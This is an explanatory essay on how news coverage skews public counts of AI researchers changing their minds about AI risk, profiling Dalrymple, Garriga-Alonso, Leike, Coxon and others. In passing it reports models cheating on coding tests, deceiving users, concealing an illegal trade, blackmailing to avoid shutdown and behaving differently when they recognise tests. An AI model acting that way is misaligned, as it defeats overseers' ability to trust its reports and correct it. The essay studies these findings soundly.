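# Selection effects in which expert mind-changes about AI risk get publicized

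## What counts as a mind-change about AI risk, and how can news coverage distort the count?

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it will become, and some have changed their minds. People outside the field follow these changes because they cannot easily judge the technical arguments but can see which way the experts are moving. However, they see only some of the changes, mostly through news coverage. An expert who becomes more worried may make headlines, while one who becomes more hopeful may write a blog post or say nothing. If this happens often, a count of publicized changes will show a trend that comes partly from the coverage.

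### Language models, alignment and AI risk

Much of the recent disagreement concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They don't write out its behaviour as a set of rules, so they discover much of what it will do by testing it. The report adds that such testing has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

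Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It is not always clear whose intentions matter, since a system can do what its maker wants and still act against its users or the wider public.

"AI risk" covers much more than catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. They class loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction. The argument about catastrophe is mostly about whether people will use very capable AI as a weapon or lose control of it. An expert can grow more worried about unemployment or online fraud without changing their mind about catastrophe, and a count of changed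 opinions about catastrophe should leave that expert out.

### What a p(doom) figure means

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published estimates vary widely. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the probability at 99.99%, Elon Musk puts it at around 20%, and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because the speakers are answering different questions.

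Experts who estimate the risk from AI may have different outcomes in mind. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over society. One person can give these outcomes very different probabilities. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer science professor who also works on alignment at a major AI lab gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. A journalist could fairly report either number as the professor's p(doom). A reader who saw 25% in one article and 85% in another a year later would conclude that the professor had become far more worried, even though the professor's views had not changed.

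Estimates of AI risk also cover different time spans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* ran to 2100, as one commenter recalled under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)*. A 10% chance within a decade is much more alarming than a 10% chance by the end of the century, but readers can't tell them apart in a list of p(doom) figures without dates.

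People also differ in what they assume about precautions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if people build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios. To give an overall probability, he would also have to account for the chance that alignment improves.

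Finally, experts' estimates of AI risk are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2023 warning is perhaps the best-known case of an expert becoming more worried, has put the probability at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios quoted beside the figure. Someone who says 10% in spring and 15% in autumn may not have changed their mind. We can be confident that someone has only when they answer the same question twice and the answers differ by more than guesses normally vary, or when they plainly say that the danger now looks larger or smaller than it did.

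### Mind-changes and the reports that resemble them

A mind-change is a stated change in a person's own estimate of the danger from AI, with or without numbers. It is a move toward concern if the estimate rises and toward hope if it falls. The direction of the change doesn't show how worried the person is now. Someone whose estimate of catastrophe goes from 80% to 40% has moved toward hope but still thinks it nearly as likely as not, while someone who goes from 0.1% to 2% has moved toward concern but may remain fairly calm.

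People often give more weight to an opinion from an expert who changed their mind than to the same opinion from one who always held it. An expert who has held a position for years presumably knows the arguments for it, so a switch suggests that something outweighed them. Changing position in public can also damage an expert's reputation, so experts are less likely to do it casually.

News reports about experts and AI risk conflate four things: a change in how dangerous the expert thinks AI is, a change in how soon the expert thinks it will arrive, a resignation by someone who was already worried, and a restatement of a firmly held view. Only the first counts as a mind-change about AI risk. In a small, clear example, Young wrote in the forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* that he was a bit less worried than a couple of years before and that his p(doom) had gone from perhaps 5% to about 1%.

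Changes about timing cause the most confusion, because the headlines often mention doom. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and around the turn of the year its forecasters revised their estimates of when very capable AI would arrive. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, lists that headline among several and explains what had changed. When the scenario came out, one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across intellectual work). By January 2026 his median was December 2030. The median is the date by which he gave even odds that the technology would exist. It does not measure how safe the technology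 would be. Someone might reason that extra years allow more work on alignment and lower their p(doom), but an observer should record that change only if the person makes it.

According to the AI Futures Project, the journalists also compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a different quantity, the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median value. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction based on the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, whose expected dates were several years later. Both errors could make the revision look larger than it was.

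A few months later the same forecasters moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Anyone who counted changes in timing as changes in views about danger would have recorded a move toward hope in January and a move toward concern in April, though the forecasts support neither conclusion.

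A single text can report some changes that suggest more risk and others that suggest less. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes how a researcher who began a PhD in 2018 came to expect AI to arrive sooner, to depend on fewer new insights, and to have a slower "takeoff", meaning a more gradual rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Earlier arrival usually worries people, while a slower takeoff usually reassures them because it leaves time to notice problems and respond. A reader can't tell from these three shifts alone whether the researcher's estimate of the danger rose or fell.

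A resignation can look like a change of mind because it has a date, a name and a well-known employer. But people often take jobs in AI safety because they are already worried, and an employee may leave over the company's conduct without having changed their view of the technology. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". That is a judgement about two companies, so counting his departure as a move toward concern would require an earlier statement in which he rated the danger lower. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of what he said, but that the rest was speculative or outside his expertise, a difference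 the media "too rarely distinguishes".

Restated views are harder to spot because the audience may be hearing them for the first time. When Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%, it spread as shocking news, although Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had voiced similar views for years. Many readers were right to find the figure striking, but his post gave no earlier level of concern to compare it with, so it didn't show that he had become more concerned. Similarly, Marcus, a sceptic, rejected the extinction scenario in an essay two days after Coxon's resignation, but the essay doesn't show that he had become more hopeful.

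### How a real change fails to arrive

Mislabelled reports put false entries into the count. Coverage can also distort the count when every report is accurate, by leaving changes out.

Suppose that ten experts study the danger from AI. Over a year, three grow more worried, three grow more hopeful, and four don't change their views, so the changes balance. If journalists write only about the three who grew more worried, even a careful reader of the news will know of three mind-changes, all toward concern, and may well conclude that the field is turning pessimistic.

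The pool is everyone whose mind-change the reader would have counted if they had heard about it. In the invented case, the pool is all ten experts, including the four who did not change their minds, because any of them might have. The publicity rate is the chance that a mind-change of a given kind reaches the reader. In the invented case, it is three out of three for moves toward concern and zero out of three for moves toward hope. The newsworthiness filter is everything that makes some mind-changes more likely than others to reach the public. It includes editors' choices, experts' reluctance to speak, and readers' habits in passing stories on, none of which requires dishonesty.

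News coverage misleads readers about the direction of mind-changes when it reports changes in one direction at a higher rate than changes in the other. A low rate alone doesn't have this effect. If journalists had picked up one worried expert and one hopeful one, readers would have missed four of the six changes and still had a fair picture of the balance. Readers can't detect a difference in rates from the news alone, since the same three stories would have appeared if three experts had grown worried and none had grown hopeful.

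Deciding who belongs in the pool needs as much care as estimating the rates. Whether Young's forum post counts depends on whether the observer regards him as an AI expert, and the observer should decide that before looking at which way he changed his mind. Including a worried software engineer but excluding a hopeful one adds a second selection effect to the one from news coverage.

A change of view can fail to reach the public at four stages. First, the expert may never state it. Strictly speaking, that isn't a mind-change, but the silence alters the count just as a missing news story would. Second, the expert may tell only colleagues, over lunch or in an internal document. Anonymous interviews are similar: the professor who spoke to AI Impacts gave two striking figures, but without a name, outsiders can't compare them with the professor's earlier statements. Third, the expert may post the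 change where few people look. The researcher with the 5.5 years of changes put them in a "shortform", a format for informal notes on a forum, and apologised for the disorganised bullet points. Fourth, the change may be public and familiar to specialists, but no news outlet reports it.

The stage at which a mind-change drops out of view determines whether anyone can recover it. An observer can search forums and blogs for changes that journalists passed over. But if the expert never mentioned the change, somebody has to ask, and the expert has to be willing to answer. The publicity rate also depends on the audience. A researcher who reads the specialist forums every day bypasses the last stage, so the rate is different for that researcher than for a newspaper reader or a legislator, even when all three are thinking about the same experts.

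The invented case assumes that hopeful changes go unreported. Whether moves toward concern actually reach the public more often than moves toward hope is an empirical question. If they do, a second question is how observers should account for the changes they don't hear about. Neither answer depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

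## Which safety researchers became more hopeful after seeing language models, and why?

Several safety researchers have become more hopeful. David Dalrymple, then at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, was hopeful in 2022, became nervous in early 2025, and by January 2026 was more optimistic than he had ever been. Other well-known optimists, such as Quintin Pope, may have been hopeful all along.

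These researchers all cite language models, which work very differently from the systems that worried people in the 2010s. As Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains, the leading method then was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody knew how to give such a system human values, since it had never encountered anything human. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text that people wrote, so they absorb a great deal about what people want and approve of before anyone trains them to behave well.

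### The first wave, 2023 and 2024

Much of the early argument was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In 2023 Pope answered one of Yudkowsky's interviews in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. His own estimate of catastrophe was about 5%, which was low for someone who had studied alignment closely, but he may never have held a much higher one. Later that year he and Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* that developers can read and adjust every number inside an AI, which nobody can do to another person's brain. Both pieces give their writers' views at the time, so neither shows that the writers had changed their minds.

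Alex Turner is a clearer example of someone who changed his mind. He helped prove theorems showing that, for most goals, the best possible strategy tends to keep options open and gather power. Many people took the theorems as support for the idea that advanced AI would seek power, an argument Turner had helped to build. In *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* (2024), he argued that this was a mistake, because the theorems describe perfect strategies and give little information about the networks that training produces.

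Matthew Barnett made the most influential argument of this period about human values. Older writing on alignment often imagined a machine that follows an instruction literally, with disastrous results, because nobody managed to specify everything people care about. In 2023 Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well whether ordinary people would find an outcome acceptable. He concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than the pessimists implied. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

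Barnett's essay was about what other people should conclude, so it is a poor guide to whether his own estimate had moved. His later position is firmer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community offers no standard argument to respond to. They published that essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world.

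### David Dalrymple

Dalrymple's optimism was surprising given the programme he had run. For almost three years he led Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the British government, before handing it to Nora Ammann in spring 2026 (ARIA, 2026). The programme's plan was based on the assumption that nobody could trust a very capable AI. Engineers would keep the AI inside a secure container and use only outputs that came with a mathematical proof of correctness.

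In a January 2026 post on X, he lowered his estimate to 5–8%. According to Transformer, that figure held even if alignment research made no further progress, which makes the drop more striking.

The drop was also a return to an earlier belief. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 piece by Vals (the pseudonym of an AI safety organiser in France) and davidad (Dalrymple's online name), recounts the history. In 2012 Dalrymple had written that he wasn't worried, because he expected intelligent minds to arrive at good values by themselves. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 changed his mind. Later in 2026, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, he instead said the turning point was AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and still beat the version that had studied them. In both accounts, he concluded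 that an AI could become extremely capable without acquiring any wisdom. By 2022 his p(doom) was above 70%.

After that he kept testing new models. With each release since GPT-2 he asked himself whether language models were becoming wise, and up to OpenAI's o3 his answer was no. He began to change his mind in 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the models had grasped what it means to be good, while earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He now thinks an AI could in principle be capable and amoral, but that the most efficient way to build a capable one involves teaching it nearly every human concept, including moral ones.

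His estimate has since fallen below 5%. The three figures (over 70%, 5–8% and under 5%) may not show a steady decline, because they may not measure the same thing. In the podcast he divided the remaining risk into five parts of roughly 1% each. The first, that he is wrong that AI tends toward wisdom, is the only one that matches the failure most alignment researchers study. The other four are that humans lose out to solar farms in a competition for land, that someone uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon, that a country launches a military strike with an untested AI weapon, and that two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

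Dalrymple also called the gradual loss of power by biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and said that it need not be bad. Someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe would therefore assign a much higher probability of catastrophe to the future he expects.

Alfour rejected the central claim, arguing that neither humans nor language models have discovered a single natural idea of goodness, and that people's moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations. He also worried about the method, saying that people who spend hours with anything start to think in its terms, and that a language model tends to amplify whatever in a person's thinking is least tied to reality. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is close to solved, or the models have fooled someone who understands the danger better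 than almost anyone.

Dalrymple accepts part of this criticism. In late 2024 he was discouraging people from long conversations with the models, and he still wants some researchers to abstain in case he is wrong. He told the podcast that his evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it, so outsiders cannot check most of what changed his mind.

Others have become more hopeful after hearing from Dalrymple. He said that Andrew Critch, another researcher who had also been above 70% in 2022, had come down to below 50%, partly through their conversations, but this needs confirmation from Critch before it counts. Richard Smith, an academic writing a book on AI and extinction, had been deeply pessimistic in December 2025. Smith (2026), in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, cited Dalrymple's post among his reasons for hope, though he admitted that he had felt hopeful before he had the reasons.

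### Adrià Garriga-Alonso

Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* on his own site and the forum LessWrong in November 2025. He wrote that he was fairly convinced of the title's claim, "more and more so over time", but gave no figures. The next month he left his job, telling the publication Transformer there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

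Garriga-Alonso's departure is better evidence of a change of mind than Jacob Coxon's, because Garriga-Alonso had explained beforehand how his views had changed. But his thesis concerns only intent-alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what its developers want. He still listed AI-assisted bioterrorism as a threat to humanity's survival, and he wanted to make sure that nobody used AI to rule forever.

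Garriga-Alonso reinterpreted experiments that other people had found alarming. In one simulation, Apollo Research had a model act as a trader under heavy pressure to make money. After receiving a tip about a merger, the model made an illegal trade and concealed the reason. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had correctly inferred from its managers' hints that they wanted the trade but didn't want to say so. He pointed out that strongly worded standing instructions could push the rate of misconduct to almost 0% or almost 100%. He thought the model was trying to please, and that clearer instructions would fix the problem.

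### Jan Leike

Leike was optimistic about alignment when he first wrote about it in 2022. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable", he wrote that by early 2025 developers were relying much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks, and that several of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 frequently deceived people, and in simulations most models were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

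This made Leike, one of the field's best-known optimists, nervous enough to write a memo for colleagues at Anthropic. He didn't publish it, and outsiders learned of it only when he mentioned in the 2026 post that it "didn't age well". By then he had become more optimistic again. A count of publicized mind-changes in mid-2025 would have missed his move toward concern, the kind of change that critics usually suspect the press of overreporting.

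Leike's 2026 post was a clear move toward hope compared with early 2025, when he was worried. The change from 2022 was smaller because he was already hopeful then. Someone comparing only those two years might call the post a restatement, though he wrote in it that he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

### Why learning from human text might help

The hopeful researchers think pretraining accomplishes much of what earlier writers expected to be hardest. Garriga-Alonso says models now understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining, although he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

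Dalrymple has the most detailed explanation of why this matters. Some of the possible sets of values an AI could start with lie in a "basin", meaning that an AI that starts there and reflects on its values will drift toward good ones. In a discussion with Vals, Dalrymple said the size of this basin depends on the training. Describing a starting point inside it takes an enormous amount of information, perhaps billions of bits. A developer who starts from a random network and writes only a reward rule would almost never supply enough. Human writing contains that information, mixed with a lot of rubbish, so training on it makes the basin easy to reach.

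He adds a second argument from research on "emergent misalignment". Researchers found that training a model on insecure code also made it praise Hitler when asked about politics. This suggests that the model represents good and evil along a single direction, so that training it toward one kind of bad behaviour makes its other behaviour worse too. If so, training a model to be honest should also make it kinder. This link might also make a badly misaligned model easier to notice, because its faults would show up in many kinds of behaviour.

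The oldest objection, which Yudkowsky's side made to Barnett, is that a model can know exactly what people value and still not be guided by it. Fraudsters, for example, understand their victims' wishes very well. Pretraining clearly gives models this knowledge, and the disagreement is over how reliably later training makes them act on it.

The same mechanism can also make models less aligned. Leike notes that Anthropic could easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Dalrymple thinks that rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to pass them by deception, and he blames too much of this training for o3's dishonesty. He thinks Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction for similar reasons, and that Claude Fable 5 was a recovery. He expects companies to correct such errors because customers dislike misaligned products. That may hold for faults that customers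 can see, but companies have much less reason to fix faults that stay hidden until the stakes are high.

### Whether developers will get more than one try

Earlier pessimists often assumed that the first misaligned superintelligence would take over before anyone could correct it. Garriga-Alonso disagrees because he expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage. New models are extremely expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from each failure. Leike similarly says that safeguards can develop step by step with the models.

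Developers can also practise on failures that they cause deliberately. Researchers train or prompt models, called "model organisms", to misbehave so that they can study the problem, much as biologists study fruit flies. Hubinger, who is far more worried than Garriga-Alonso, also values them because they let researchers make repeated attempts.

The disagreement is over whether this process will still work once AI is more powerful than people. Amodei expects problems to become much more likely at that point, because an AI could suddenly do many more things, including hide its actions. If a model successfully takes control, people may be unable to learn from it the way a developer can learn from a model that cheats on a coding test. Yudkowsky and others also doubt there is enough time for many rounds of correction. Leike concedes that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that researchers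 have little time to work out how to align the resulting systems.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a scale of how difficult alignment might be, with "steam engine" as one of the easier levels. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* illustrates that level by using Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how many person-years went into making steam engines safe between about 1700 and 1900. Steam engineers eventually succeeded by learning from accidents, but they had two centuries, and no single accident could have ended the effort.

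### Simple fixes and the audit scores

Leike's main evidence is a series of measurements made during 2025 with a method Anthropic calls automated auditing. Staff give one AI, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as an assistant that helps people shop on the dark web, or a model facing shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third AI reads the exchange and scores how badly the model behaved.

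By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May. Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. The fixes were often simple. To stop models from committing acts such as blackmail, Anthropic added example conversations, practice scenarios and artificial data about which responses to reward. The rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

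Other research somewhat supports the idea that modest interventions can work. Garriga-Alonso cites a 2025 experiment in which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a simple detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for avoiding what the detector flagged. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the model hadn't learned to fool the detector, since the researchers never updated it during training. The evidence on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, was less encouraging because larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak unless developers specifically trained them to resist.

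Critics question how well these scores reflect behaviour outside the tests. In its documentation for Opus 4.5, the best performer in Leike's comparison, Anthropic reported that the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt asked it to say that the task was impossible. Leike calls auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

The more serious worry is that models behave well because they can tell they are being tested. Leike's team examined the internal workings of models to estimate how much this awareness affected the results, and found a set of training data that had been causing a lot of it in Opus 4.5. When they removed the data, the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, but weaker evidence about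 models whose awareness researchers don't know how to detect.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that this second situation is arriving. The writer, who has worked on AI for over fifteen years, had expected language models to become ordinary tools once people understood them, as earlier waves of AI did. After watching the technology improve from the inside, the writer has become more concerned and now thinks that models are so aware of their situation that future tests will reveal almost nothing about how they would act without human control.

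### Models that are not yet superhuman

The hopeful and worried researchers agree about a good deal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger accepted that today's models are mostly well aligned but worried about what comes later. His main concern is overseeing systems that are smarter than the people checking them. If people can't understand a model's work well enough to recognise good answers, their ratings may reward answers that merely look good, and training would then make the model better at producing those.

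Leike agrees that this is the hard part. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Methods that rely on this, including the audits, would also stop working if people no longer could. His team spent much of 2025 on "scalable oversight", which uses AI to help people check work they couldn't judge alone, and made little progress on tasks with no clear right answer.

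Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. In that narrow respect he too became more hopeful. But he thinks many methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on effort, and has written that political will, international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Garriga-Alonso expects to reach a low level of risk with roughly the existing tools. He answered the objection that models are merely too weak to take over by saying that researchers can read the models' reasoning and have never seen them plan a takeover.

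A commenter under *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy* made the same objection, arguing that most of the danger comes from superintelligence a few years after the first transformative AI. On this view, good behaviour by today's assistants is evidence that people will have capable help in preparing for superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that the preparation will succeed.

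Leike argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. Such an AI would be at roughly human level, so researchers could still check its work, and it could then work on aligning a superintelligence. But they would have to trust its judgement in thousands of small decisions. One reader replied under his post that human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. Many copies of one model might all make the same subtle mistake, with nobody independent to catch it.

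### What 2026 has added

There is now some evidence on whether AI can do this research. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could devise training that reduces ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed on each failure, and the agents' approach outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This is encouraging for Leike's plan, but the researchers chose this kind of task partly because success is measurable, and the tasks that held back his team in 2025 lack such a measure.

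Some people closer to the middle expect both optimists and pessimists to keep finding support for their views. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. On this view, optimists can point to each new model's better scores while pessimists have more to fear from it.

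Of the three, Dalrymple has most clearly changed position since, becoming even more hopeful. Hubinger's widely shared figure from September 2026 is what one would expect given his 2025 view that current models were well aligned and the difficult part was still to come.

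## Do moves toward concern get more coverage than moves toward hope?

Moves toward concern probably do get more coverage, but the evidence is weaker than the usual examples suggest. Many famous warnings about AI did not involve a change of mind, and some moves toward hope have appeared in large newspapers and magazines. Researchers have studied the general tone of AI news, but those studies don't measure how often journalists report each kind of mind-change.

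### One researcher in one month

On 4 January 2026 the Guardian published a warning from David Dalrymple that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of advanced AI, and outlets in several countries repeated it. That same month Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction to 5–8%, which the specialist publication Transformer reported. People who read only newspapers would have seen his warning but not learned that he had become much less worried.

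The comparison is useful because Dalrymple made both statements in the same month, while holding the same job. A difference in fame therefore can't explain why one got more coverage than the other, as it might when a famous professor's warning gets more attention than a junior researcher's reassurance.

Journalists can't report an estimate before the expert has given it, so the order of the two events also matters. Vals and davidad mention the 5–8% figure in a discussion that links to an X post from 15 January, so they wrote at least part of it eleven or more days after the Guardian's article. Dalrymple's announcement of the figure probably came after the warning too, though the exact day is uncertain. But he said in the discussion that he had seen the encouraging evidence "over the last year or so", so he had probably become more hopeful before the Guardian's article appeared, which its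 readers had no way of knowing.

The warning and the lower estimate are consistent, since someone can believe that the world is badly prepared and that things will most likely turn out well. Dalrymple still called a risk of 5–8% "unacceptable" and worth more effort to reduce. Transformer noted that even 5%, the low end of his range, might make AI more dangerous than nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined, on some estimates of those risks.

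The January episode doesn't compare a move toward concern with a move toward hope. The Guardian published a warning that readers could easily take as a sign that an expert had grown more worried, but Dalrymple's actual change of mind was toward hope. The episode supports the claim that worried statements get more coverage better than it supports the same claim about worried mind-changes.

No large general outlet appears to have reported the lower estimate, but this is weak evidence that they all ignored it. Search engines cover recent weeks much better than last January, and a sentence deep in a long article is easy to miss. The warning was also easier for other outlets to report because a newspaper had already written it up, whereas someone had to notice the lower estimate on X and decide that it was a story.

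Even Transformer used the change mainly to introduce a more cautious argument. It called such reassuring moves "remarkable" in an article headlined "No, alignment isn't solved", then explained why the hardest problem remained. When Dalrymple's estimate later fell below 5%, he discussed it at length on Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who already follow AI. He had already written in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, his debate with Gabriel Alfour, that alignment was "much much easier than I had thought".

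### Two departures

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was probably the most widely publicized departure in AI safety history. His post received more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The news rose to the top of the Wall Street Journal's homepage, and *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) described dozens of politicians around the world calling for new safety rules. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A week after the resignation, Time published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a feature about alarm inside the industry.

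Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job nine months earlier because he had grown more hopeful. Transformer opened its article with his departure and quoted him several times, but his story got far less coverage elsewhere than Coxon's.

Coxon may not have changed his mind at all, so the apparently enormous contrast may be misleading. His post accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg compares it with several earlier warnings but doesn't mention a time when Coxon thought the danger was smaller. For now, his resignation can't be counted as a move toward concern.

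Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, had written that he was becoming more convinced over time that alignment would happen by default. His departure, which followed this stated mind-change, got a few paragraphs in a specialist publication, while the one that may not have involved any mind-change got 100 million views. Anyone who counts famous departures as mind-changes will therefore get a badly distorted count, though this comparison doesn't show that journalists favour moves toward concern over moves toward hope.

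Coxon left Anthropic, one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, while Garriga-Alonso had worked at small research organisations. Most outlets would find a resignation from Anthropic more interesting, whatever the reason. A fair test would need someone who left Anthropic or OpenAI because the danger looked smaller than expected.

The date also mattered a great deal. Lichtenberg gives view counts for two earlier resignations that also came with warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", got roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post got about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, though the counts cover different periods and are only roughly comparable.

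All three were warnings, so direction can't explain these gaps. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in September 2026, partly because many people had turned against data centres that year. Whatever the reason, comparing a September warning with a reassurance from the previous December mixes the effects of direction and timing. Sharma is a better match for Garriga-Alonso, since he resigned only two months later. His post still reached about a million people, though it wasn't a sensation.

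Leike's case is more informative, because he has moved toward both concern and hope. His 2024 resignation post criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. By his own later account he lost some of his confidence in alignment by early 2025, so the post doesn't mark a move toward concern. In January 2026 he wrote that he was more optimistic than ever. That essay reached a fairly large specialist audience, including through *Links For February 2026* (2026), a monthly list of recommended reading on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten. The list summarised his argument that alignment looked increasingly solvable but didn't mention that he had been more worried a year before, so its readers weren't told that he had changed his mind.

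Torres (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that there appeared to have been a "coordinated effort" to publicize Coxon's resignation, and linked to a Wall Street Journal report. If that is right, part of the difference in coverage came from people promoting the story. This wouldn't make Coxon's claims less true, but it would make the view count a poor guide to what journalists find interesting on their own.

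### The best-known moves toward concern

Geoffrey Hinton is the standard example of a move toward concern. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. As Lichtenberg recounts, he told the New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away and was now lowering that estimate, so the change he described was about timing. His widely quoted odds of 10% to 20% are about danger, but he has no comparable earlier figure. It is still reasonable to count his case as a move toward concern, because he gave up his job to warn people about a danger he had never campaigned on before.

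Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, also changed his mind in 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, he came to expect human-level AI much sooner and began to take seriously the possibility that people would lose control of it. He later led the *International AI Safety Report*, so many people who know him mainly for his warnings may not realise that he once worried much less.

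Paul Christiano is harder to classify. In September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". The word "now" suggests a change, but the headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented his statement as support for an earlier warning. Christiano had already published estimates in 2023 that included a 22% chance of AI taking over. His view of how soon it could happen seems to have changed most.

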